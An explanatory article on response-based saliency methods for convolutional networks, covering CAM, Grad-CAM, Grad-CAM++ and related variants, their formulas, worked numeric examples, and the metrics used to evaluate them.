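# Response-based explanation of convolutional networks: saliency maps built from intermediate feature maps

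## Feature maps, class scores and three ways to explain a prediction

Response-based explanation is a family of techniques for finding which parts of an image led a convolutional neural network (CNN) to its prediction. A CNN classifies an image by passing it through many layers of small pattern detectors and then computing a score for each possible class. Each layer produces grids of numbers, which response-based methods use to build a saliency map. This map is a grid laid over the image that shows how important each location is for one class.

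Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used such a map in *RISE* to investigate an apparent mistake. A standard network predicted "cow" as well as "sheep" for a photograph of several sheep. The saliency map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, which led them to suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

A saliency map should show what the network used, which may be the background or only part of the object. The literature calls this property faithfulness. A map can look like the output of an object detector, but its purpose is not to locate objects. *TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) includes a map for an image of the class "velvet", a material with no outline to find. Most of the methods are also post hoc, meaning that they explain a trained classifier (the explained network) without changing its weights.

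### From pixels to class scores

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of numbers, often covering 3×3 positions. The network slides it across the image and, at each position, multiplies each of its numbers by the value underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Usually, a function called ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map, or channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input, so later layers can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

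Networks also shrink the maps from layer to layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) introduced VGG-16, one of the two CNNs on which most papers in this field test their methods. Its 3×3 convolutions preserve the size of the grid, but each of its five max-pooling steps halves both sides by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 window. For an image of 224×224 pixels, the grid shrinks to 112×112, then 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. The last convolutional layer comes just before the fifth pooling step, so its 512 feature maps measure 14×14.

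The other standard test case is ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It passes through the same sizes but continues convolving at 7×7:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Size of each feature map | Number of maps | Image area per cell, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 2×2 |
| Stage 2 | 56×56 | 256 | 4×4 |
| Stage 3 | 28×28 | 512 | 8×8 |
| Stage 4 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 16×16 |
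| Stage 5 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 32×32 |

The last column is simple division. The value in a feature-map cell depends on a much larger part of the image than this suggests, because each 3×3 filter combines neighbouring cells. The column still gives a fair idea of how coarse a saliency map from the final stage must be, since that stage has 49 cells for the whole image.

The network must then turn its maps into class scores. VGG-16 does this with three fully connected layers, in which every unit reads every number from the layer below. ResNet-50 has a much simpler ending. Global average pooling replaces each feature map by its mean, so 2,048 maps become 2,048 numbers, and a single linear layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ for its number of cells and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias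 term, the score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k, \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} A^k(x,y).$$

This raw score is the logit. It can take any value, and the softmax function converts the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j}}.$$

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability. If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.867. If the second logit falls from 2 to 0, the probability of the first class rises to 0.965, although its own logit has not changed. An explanation of the probability therefore involves the other classes as well, whereas an explanation of the logit concerns the evidence for the class itself.

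### The common recipe

Most methods that combine feature maps follow one procedure. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, write it as

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $L^c$ is the saliency map for class $c$, $\alpha_k^c$ is the channel weight of feature map $k$, and $h$ is usually ReLU. In practice the steps are these:

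1. Choose a target layer, most often the last convolutional one, and run the image through the network to obtain its feature maps.
2. Find a channel weight for each map, stating how much that map matters for the class.
3. Multiply every map by its weight and add the maps cell by cell.
4. Apply ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero.
5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image, normally by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells.
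6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range.

For example, suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps. The first has weight 1 and holds 4 in the top left cell and 2 in the bottom left. The second has weight −1 and holds 3 in the top right and 1 in the bottom left. All other cells are 0. The weighted sum is 4 and −3 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, and rescaling then gives 1 and 0 in the top row and 0.25 and 0 in the bottom row.

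The top right cell contained evidence against the class and the bottom right contained no evidence, yet both are 0 after ReLU. ReLU is usually applied to remove features with a negative influence, as Lee, Park and colleagues explain in *LFI-CAM* (2021). A dark region on a finished map can therefore mean either evidence against the class or no evidence. The original method, class activation mapping (CAM), had no ReLU in its formula. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, only added up the weighted maps.

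Papers also disagree on whether to rescale a map before or after enlarging it. *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism* (Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2022) rescales most maps first in its experiments, but enlarges first for two methods, following those methods' own papers. The order makes little difference because rescaling only shifts and stretches the values, so both orders rank the pixels identically. But interpolation can lower a peak, so the maximum of a map rescaled first may end up slightly below 1.

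Methods differ mainly in step 2. Adding up maps takes little computation, but a good value for $\alpha_k^c$ is hard to find. It may come from the classifier's own weights, from derivatives, from extra runs of the network or from training. Methods also differ in the target layer, and some merge maps from several layers, which is called fusion. A few give every cell its own weight, so $\alpha_k^c$ is a grid.

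### Gradients, perturbations and responses

Researchers usually sort explanation methods by the information they use. A gradient-based method uses derivatives of the class score, which measure how fast the score changes as the value of a pixel or feature map cell increases. The network computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass, as it does in training. Grad-CAM, the best-known gradient-based method, averages the derivatives over each feature map and uses the result as the channel weight.

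A perturbation-based method changes the input many times and records how the class score changes. RISE multiplies the image by thousands of random masks that dim some regions and leave others visible, then runs each masked copy through the network. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by the probability that the network gave the class under each mask. A pixel scores high if the probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible. The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so Petsiuk and colleagues could treat the network as a black box.

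A response-based method derives the saliency map by combining the network's own intermediate feature maps, though the term took some years to settle on this meaning. In *Attention Branch Network* (2019), Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues recognised only two kinds of visual explanation: gradient-based methods, which used a gradient together with the forward response, and response-based methods, which used the forward response alone. Their example of a response-based method was CAM, and they considered it a drawback that such models required changing and retraining the network. They had no separate category for perturbation methods.

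By the time of *TAME*, the emphasis had moved from the forward pass to the model's intermediate representations, and Ntrougkas and colleagues describe response-based methods as those that combine them. Their list includes CAM, but also SISE and Poly-CAM, which run the network many times for a single map. The definition no longer implies retraining either, since SISE, Poly-CAM and TAME itself all work on a frozen classifier. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) keeps this definition and adds a fourth family, relevance-based methods, which pass a share of the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules.

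Researchers disagree about where to draw the border between the families, and Score-CAM is the standard example. It uses each feature map as a mask on the image, takes the resulting class score as that map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps in the usual way. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced it as a method based on class activation mapping, and *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) places it in a separate CAM family. Lee and colleagues call it a hybrid of perturbation and response. *TAME* and *T-TAME* count it as perturbation-based, and Eshghi and colleagues put it in a joint class of gradient-free and perturbation methods.

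Even one research group has classified SISE in two ways. Gkartzonika and colleagues listed it under perturbation in 2022, and a few months later, in *TAME*, two of the same three researchers listed it under response. *T-TAME* describes perturbation- and response-based methods as working without gradients, yet its response-based examples include Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which needs several backward passes to collect gradients. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) divides the methods differently, with one class for those that interpret feature maps from the forward pass and a separate "gradient-free" class for those that manipulate activation maps.

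These disagreements are mostly about labels. The schemes mix two separate questions: what a method adds up, and where it gets the weights. Taken literally, "combines intermediate representations" would cover Grad-CAM as well, which nobody files there. With the two questions apart, the methods fall into place without much argument:

| Method | What it combines | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
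| CAM | Feature maps of the last layer | The classifier's final linear layer |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of one layer | Averaged gradients |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps of one layer | Class scores of masked images |
| SISE | Feature maps of several layers | Class scores of masked images |
| IIA | Feature maps of several layers | Gradients |
| TAME | Feature maps of several layers | A small trained module |
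| RISE | Random masks | Class scores of masked images |

On this view, RISE is the only method in the table that does not use feature maps. The practical differences between the methods, such as running time and sensitivity to noisy gradients, result largely from the differences listed in the right-hand column.

### Four measures of a saliency map

Nearly every comparison uses the same four metrics. Each tests the map by altering the image and measuring how the class score changes, where the score is normally the softmax probability. All four have known flaws, some of them serious.

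Average Drop and Increase in Confidence come from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*. They multiply the image by its saliency map, pixel by pixel, so that unimportant regions go dark, and feed the result back to the network. Let $Y_i$ be the class score for the full image $i$ and $O_i$ the score for the masked one. Over $N$ images,

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

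The drop is divided by the original score, so falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.2 to 0.1 both count as 50%. If the score rises, the drop counts as zero. A smaller drop is considered better because a good map should keep what the prediction depends on.

Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images for which $O_i$ is greater than $Y_i$. Higher values are better. It measures how often the score rises when the mask removes distracting context, but not by how much. It is best read together with Average Drop because, as Ntrougkas and colleagues point out, a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and so gets a perfect Average Drop of 0% but the worst possible Increase in Confidence, also 0%.

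Many papers make the test harder by retaining only the highest-valued pixels, and they write the share retained in brackets. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, Gkartzonika and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 32.12% with the whole map, 58.65% with the top half of the pixels and 84.15% with the top 15%. Results also vary with the experimental set-up. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had reported 46.56% for the same method with the whole map, also on VGG-16 and images from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, but they used a different trained copy of the network and a different set of test images. Average Drop values are therefore rarely comparable outside a single experiment.

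Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, test a map's ranking of the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the image step by step, the most important first, and measures the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction removed. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small, so lower is better. Insertion adds the pixels back in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better. Both areas lie between 0 and 1.

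The deletion and insertion tests fill in missing pixels differently. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the outline of the restored region can itself look like an object. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon.

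## Class activation mapping: weights read from the classifier

In class activation mapping (CAM), Zhou and colleagues used the weights of the classifier's final linear layer as channel weights. In a network that ends like ResNet-50, this makes the mean of the resulting map exactly equal to the class score.

### Splitting the class score by location

Writing out the channel averages in the formula for the class score and then swapping the two sums gives

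$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} A^k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c A^k(x,y).$$

The inner sum on the right is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k(x,y).$$

Each cell holds the evidence for class $c$ at that location, and the mean over all cells is the logit. Zhou and colleagues used sums instead of the means in this formula, so the cells of their map add up to the logit.

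They also set the bias term to zero, since it hardly affected accuracy. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, keeps the bias and applies the whole linear layer to each cell separately. Each cell then has its own logits, and averaging these over all cells gives exactly the image's logits.

For example, suppose the last layer has two feature maps,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

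with weights 1 and −0.5. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The class activation map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its mean is also 0.5. ReLU turns both −1s into 0, which raises the mean to 1. The map after ReLU therefore accounts for a score twice as high as the one the network computed, because it leaves out the evidence against the class. Rescaling then removes the link to the score altogether.

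Even the raw map splits the score among cells of the last layer, not among pixels, and neighbouring cells depend on overlapping areas of the image. In a photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 assigned the cells on the web to "spider web", but some of them switched to "garden spider" when Karjauv covered the spider with a plain mask. When Karjauv instead removed the spider with an image generator, the cells stayed at "spider web". Putting the same mask on the spider-free picture made them switch again. The edge of the mask had evidently affected the cells next to it, rather than the network using the web as a clue to a missing spider. However, this is one image, and Karjauv could not explain why the cells switched to "garden spider" in particular.

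Averaging can also harm the prediction, because weak responses elsewhere can dilute strong evidence in a few cells. Karjauv tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually misclassify. The network classified only 7.2% of them correctly, but the right class scored highest in at least one cell in 38.9%. The second test is easier because only one of the 49 cells has to be right, so the gap overstates how much averaging alone reduces accuracy.

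### The architecture that CAM requires

The sums can be swapped only if the network computes the logits from the feature maps using just averaging and one linear layer. ResNet-50 meets this condition without modification. VGG-16 does not, because its three fully connected layers, with ReLU between them, combine the cells so that a logit can no longer be split into one contribution per cell. CAM also cannot use an earlier target layer, because the classifier has no weights for that layer's maps.

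Zhou and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They removed enough of the final layers to keep a grid of 13×13 or 14×14 cells, because finer grids located objects better. They then added a 3×3 convolution with 1,024 filters, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer, and continued training the networks on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

The new ending, or head, made the rebuilt networks less accurate. Fukui and colleagues later reprinted the VGG-16 figures and measured the change themselves for two stronger networks. One of these was VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's values during training. The table gives top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong.

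| Network | Original head | CAM head | Change in points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | +8.5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | +3.1 | Zhou and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 31.2% | 33.4% | +2.2 | Zhou and colleagues |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 26.24% | 27.42% | +1.18 | Fukui and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 22.19% | 22.11% | −0.08 | Fukui and colleagues |

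AlexNet's error rose most, but adding two convolutional layers before the pooling brought it back down to 44.9%. ResNet-152 lost no accuracy. Fukui and colleagues point out that it already ended in global average pooling and a linear layer, so there was little to replace.

The restriction matters less today than it did in 2015. According to *NObSP* (2026), which adapts CAM to its own way of splitting up a network's output, virtually all classification architectures have a linear final layer. However, CAM also needs the pooling to come directly before that layer, so VGG-16 does not qualify even though its final layer is linear.

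Karjauv trained two copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, one with the usual linear layer after pooling and one with a three-layer head. The three-layer version was slightly more accurate, at 71.4% against 70.5%. But when Karjauv applied each head to single cells, the linear head gave the right class to 52.8% of object cells and the three-layer head to only 16.3%. The deeper head may rely on combinations of features that come together only after pooling, when evidence from all over the image is in one list of numbers. Its cell scores also no longer average to the image's score.

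Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients, so it works on networks without a suitable head. Fukui and colleagues responded to the loss of accuracy with Attention Branch Network, which makes the map part of the classifier.

### Finding objects without location labels

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps mainly as object detectors, using the ILSVRC 2014 benchmark from the yearly ImageNet competition. The benchmark allows five guesses per image, each with a class and a box. At least one guess must name the right class and overlap sufficiently with the true box. To get a box from a map, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

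The rebuilt GoogLeNet, trained on class labels without boxes, had a top-5 localisation error of 42.9% on the test set. Zhou and colleagues reduced the error to 37.1% by choosing the boxes differently. They took a tight and a loose box from each of the two most likely classes and one loose box from the third, using two of the five guesses for extra boxes instead of extra classes. A fully supervised AlexNet, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%.

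CAM's result became famous because its 37.1% error was close to 34.2%, but the comparison is between a newer network and an older one. Fully supervised GoogLeNet reached 26.7%, so training without boxes raised the error by more than ten points on roughly the same architecture. Comparing CAM with the existing gradient maps gives a fairer measure of what it added. On the same test, the gradient maps had an error of 46.4%, and CAM had 42.9% before the change in box selection.

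The type of pooling also affected localisation. Zhou and colleagues trained a second GoogLeNet with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each map. It classified almost as well, but its localisation error on the validation images was 45.3%, compared with 43.0% for average pooling. They argue that averaging encourages the network to respond to more of the object, because every part it detects raises the average, whereas a maximum depends only on the strongest cell.

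CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive parts of an object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) counts this as a limitation because localisation aims to cover the full object. A faithful explanation does not have to cover the full object.

### Small parts and negative weights

*Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) traces the undersized boxes to three steps of the procedure and proposes a correction for each.

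In one example, one channel responds to a bird's head and another to its body. Their peak values are similar, around 60, but the head covers fewer cells, so average pooling gives 2.5 for the head and 9.9 for the body. Training gives the head channel a weight of 0.04 and the body channel 0.01, so that they contribute almost equally to the score (0.100 and 0.099). The map applies these weights to the original values instead of the averages, so the head peaks about four times as high as the body.

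Their remedy, thresholded average pooling, averages only the active cells of each map:

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \mathbf{1}[A^k(x,y) > \tau_k]\, A^k(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} \mathbf{1}[A^k(x,y) > \tau_k]}, \qquad \tau_k = \theta \max_{x,y} A^k(x,y).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The value of $\theta$ was 0.1 or 0, depending on the network. In the 2×2 example above, ordinary average pooling gives 1 for both maps, but thresholded pooling gives 4 and 2. This correction changes the classifier, so it requires training.

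Negative weights cause another problem. Bae and colleagues found that channels with negative weights overlap with the object about as much as channels with positive weights do, although one would expect them to respond to the background. For instance, a channel that responds to a cat's body has a negative weight for "dog". Dogs' bodies look similar, so the channel also responds to them and darkens that part of the map for "dog". Negative weight clamping sets all negative weights to zero before adding up the maps. ReLU acts after the addition, so in a cell with contributions of +3 and −2, ReLU leaves 1, whereas clamping leaves 3.

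The last correction changes the threshold used to draw the box. If many channels peak at the same spot, the map's maximum is extremely high, and a threshold set as a share of that maximum excludes most of the object. Bae and colleagues based the threshold on the map's 90th percentile instead. The next table shows how often VGG-16's top prediction had both the right class and the right box. CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

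| Correction | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.05% | 41.91% |
| Thresholded average pooling | 48.53% | 45.29% |
| Negative weight clamping | 44.15% | 42.39% |
| Percentile threshold | 48.45% | 44.04% |
| All three | 61.30% | 45.40% |

Part of the gain from thresholded pooling comes from better classification accuracy, which rose from 69.95% to 74.91% on CUB. On ImageNet, thresholded pooling alone achieved nearly as much as all three corrections together. Bae and colleagues suggest that birds benefit more because the parts that distinguish species are small. ImageNet photographs also often contain several objects, so channels with negative weights may well be responding to an object of another class, in which case clamping those weights does harm.

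Settings of this kind do not transfer well between image datasets. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) tested how many of the lowest map values to discard. On CUB, the best cut-off was the 45th or 60th percentile, depending on the network, but on OpenImages any cut-off above zero made every network worse.

The corrected maps are harder to defend as explanations. In the bird example, the head and the body contribute equally to the score, but the head's contribution comes from fewer cells, so each of those cells does count for more. Clamping discards evidence that lowered the score. With thresholded pooling, each channel has its own divisor, so the mean of the usual weighted sum no longer equals the score. The corrections produce better boxes, as Bae and colleagues intended, but the maps no longer account exactly for the logit.

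### Comparing maps between classes

A deeper problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, pointed out that two networks can therefore make identical predictions and still have different CAM maps. If the added amount is the same in every cell, subtracting the map's minimum removes it. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, described a change that this subtraction does not remove. Adding $\delta$ to the weights that connect one channel $i$ to all the classes raises every logit by $\delta F_i$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes every map by $\delta A^i(x,y)$, which varies from cell to cell.

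The earlier example can show this if it has a second class, with weights 0.5 and −1. The two logits are 0.5 and −0.5, and the first class has a probability of 0.731. Now add 1 to the weight of the second feature map for both classes. The logits become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability is still 0.731. The map for the first class, though, changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

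Two cells that counted against the class now count in its favour, although the network's predictions are unchanged for every image. The sign of a cell in a single map therefore means little for questions about probabilities.

The difference between two raw maps does not have this problem, because the shift cancels. In the example, subtracting the second class's map from the first gives 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, both before and after the change. The mean of this difference is 1, which is the gap between the logits, and that gap determines the ratio of the two probabilities. The subtraction has to come before ReLU and rescaling, because rescaling sets each map's maximum to 1 separately. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) show that subtracting the finished maps for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" reveals nothing useful about how the network tells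 the breeds apart.

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted maps whose cells add up to a probability, so that a value of 0.02 means the same for every class. Applying softmax in each cell and then averaging does not achieve this for an ordinary classifier. Suppose two cells have logits of (4, 0) and (0, 2) for two classes. The averaged logits are (2, 1), which give the first class a probability of 0.731. Applying softmax in each cell gives that class 0.982 and 0.119, which average to 0.551.

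CAPE's solution is to change the classifier so that its prediction is a sum over cells by definition. Let $M'_c$ be the class activation map with the bias added, and $\bar{M}'$ the average of these maps over all classes. The contribution of a cell to class $c$ is

$$\hat{P}_c(x,y) = \frac{e^{M'_c(x,y)}}{\sum_j e^{M'_j(x,y)}} \cdot \frac{e^{\bar{M}'(x,y)}}{\sum_{x',y'} e^{\bar{M}'(x',y')}}.$$

The left fraction is the probability of the class within the cell, and the right fraction is the cell's share of the whole image. Summing $\hat{P}_c$ over the cells gives CAPE's probability for the class. In the husky photograph, that probability was 1.9 percentage points higher for "husky" than for "malamute", and Chowdhury and colleagues could divide this difference exactly among the regions of the dog. Shifting one channel's weights for all classes now changes the prediction, because it changes the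 cells' shares.

CAPE's maps were more specific to each class than CAM's. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the highlighted regions for the two most likely classes overlapped by 84.4% with CAM and by 11.0% with CAPE fitted to a finished network. Average Drop worsened from 12.6% to 17.5%. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that CAPE plays down the parts that similar classes share, such as a dog's torso, so the masked image lacks evidence that the classifier needs. Their variant μ-CAPE uses $M'_c + \bar{M}'$ without the softmax and lowers Average Drop to 12.7%, but its cells no longer add up to the probability.

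CAPE also lowers accuracy on ImageNet, from 76.13% to 74.42% when fitted to a finished network and to 74.64% when trained from scratch. More importantly, its predictions often differ from those of the classifier it learned from, so Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using its maps to explain the original network's decisions.

CALM, a method from Kim and colleagues, treats the location of the decisive clue as an unknown that the network must infer. One branch estimates where the clue is, and another estimates the class for each possible location. The network multiplies the two estimates at each location and sums the products to get the class probability. Kim and colleagues tested CALM on pairs of bird species that differ in only a few known body parts. The score measured how precisely the difference between the two species' maps picked out those parts. CALM scored 34.3% and CAM 29.6%, but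 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.5% with CAM to 70.4% with CALM.

Oh and Noh keep the original classifier for the prediction and train a copy of its head for the maps. The copy uses a sigmoid function to convert each class's logit into a probability separately, so adding the same amount to every logit changes the probabilities, which it would not do under softmax. With CAM maps on ResNet-50, this cut Average Drop on CUB from 44.17% to 13.86%. On VGG-16 and a collection of car photographs, it raised Average Drop from 31.45% to 43.58%. Accuracy does not suffer, but the channel weights in the map are no longer the ones that produced the prediction.

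## Weights taken from gradients

Grad-CAM replaces CAM's classifier weights with gradients, which can be computed for any trained CNN. In a network with the same type of final layers as ResNet-50, the two methods give the same map. In other networks Grad-CAM is an approximation, and most of its successors are designed to correct one of its errors.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set the channel weight to the average derivative of the logit over the feature map:

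$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(x,y)}.$$

The backward pass only has to run from the logit to the target layer, and the remaining steps are the usual ones.

Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to CAM's when the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The class score is then $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$, where $F_k$ is the mean of feature map $k$ over its $Z$ cells. Raising any one cell by 1 therefore changes the score by $w_k^c/Z$. Grad-CAM averages these identical derivatives, so its weight for the map is also $w_k^c/Z$. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which has 49 cells per map, every Grad-CAM weight is the CAM weight divided by 49. Rescaling removes this factor, so the only remaining difference is Grad-CAM's ReLU.

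In VGG-16, the backward pass goes through all three fully connected layers, so the derivatives differ between cells and between images. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the resulting weight as a partial linearisation, which means that the rest of the network is approximated by a linear function that is accurate only near the given image.

The Grad-CAM paper also compared its maps with those from a slower method, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. The rank correlation with the slower method was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so the agreement was weak for both.

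### Any target, without retraining

Grad-CAM does not change the network it explains, so the network loses no accuracy. Its bounding boxes on ImageNet were about as good as those from the VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM. With one guess per image, the localisation error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM was slightly better, at 45.14% against 46.41%.

Any differentiable output can replace the class score in the formula. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about images. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. For networks that write captions, they used the logarithm of the caption's probability as the score.

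In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, which it had learned to do because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

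Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the evidence against a class, which ReLU normally hides. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the reversed map for "cat" should highlight the dog. Hiding this evidence helps locate objects. Without the ReLU, the localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% in a simpler version of the ImageNet test.

### Grad-CAM++ and small features

Averaging the derivative over the whole map gives small features low weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with three feature maps of 80 cells, which respond to different parts of an object. The maps have 15, 4 and 2 active cells, and both the activation and the derivative are 1 in active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part is less than a seventh as bright as the largest in the saliency map. The same can happen when several objects of one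 class in an image activate different channels.

Their method, Grad-CAM++, replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y}\beta^k(x,y)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k(x,y)}\right), \qquad Y_c = e^{S_c}.$$

Ideally, the factors $\beta^k$ would give all three maps in the example the same weight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived a formula for these factors from second and third derivatives. Computing it takes only one backward pass if the rest of the network consists of linear layers and ReLU. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ lowered Average Drop from 46.56% to 36.84% and raised Increase in Confidence from 13.42% to 17.05%. On the smaller PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, Average Drop also improved, but Increase in Confidence fell from 21.43% to 18.96%.

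Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation. For instance, it treats the factors as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$. They also simplified the final formula. Wherever the derivative is not zero,

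$$\beta^k(x,y) = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(x,y)}\displaystyle\sum_{x',y'}A^k(x',y')}.$$

In the example, this gives the three maps weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together than Grad-CAM's weights. In a real network, the second term in the denominator is usually tiny. For one image on VGG-16, most of the factors were between 0.48 and 0.53, and they also clustered around 0.5 across 10,000 images. If the factor were constant, it would have no effect after rescaling, and the weights in the example would return to the ratio 15:4:2. The formula can also fail badly when the denominator is close to zero, and the most extreme factor was about −1.4 million.

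In practice, Grad-CAM++ is close to Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives set to zero. Lerma and Lucas tested this simpler version on 4,219 images by masking each image with its saliency map and comparing the resulting class probabilities. On average, the probability was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with the simpler version. When they took the gradients of the probability instead of the logit, the two figures were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the negative derivatives, and dropping them does not solve the problem of small features.

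Even this improvement may depend on the set-up. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) compared gradient-based methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM by only 0.23 percentage points on VGG-16, and slightly worse on ResNet-50. Cai regards Grad-CAM++ as a good localiser but not a reliable explainer, because it consistently highlights the foreground.

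### When averaging cancels the evidence

Averaging causes a more basic problem when derivatives vary within a map. Suppose a layer has one feature map and the logit has these derivatives:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The derivatives average to 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and the saliency map is blank. If one linear layer without a bias computes the logit from these four cells, the derivatives are simply that layer's weights. Multiplying each value by its own weight gives

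$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A}\odot A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The four products add up to 1, which is the logit. The top left cell supported the class and the two cells on the right counted against it, but Grad-CAM reports none of this.

Grad-CAM++ does no better, because it discards the two negative derivatives and gives the channel a positive weight. Its map is therefore a multiple of $A$. After rescaling, the cells on the right have a value of 0.33 and appear to support the class, although they lowered the score.

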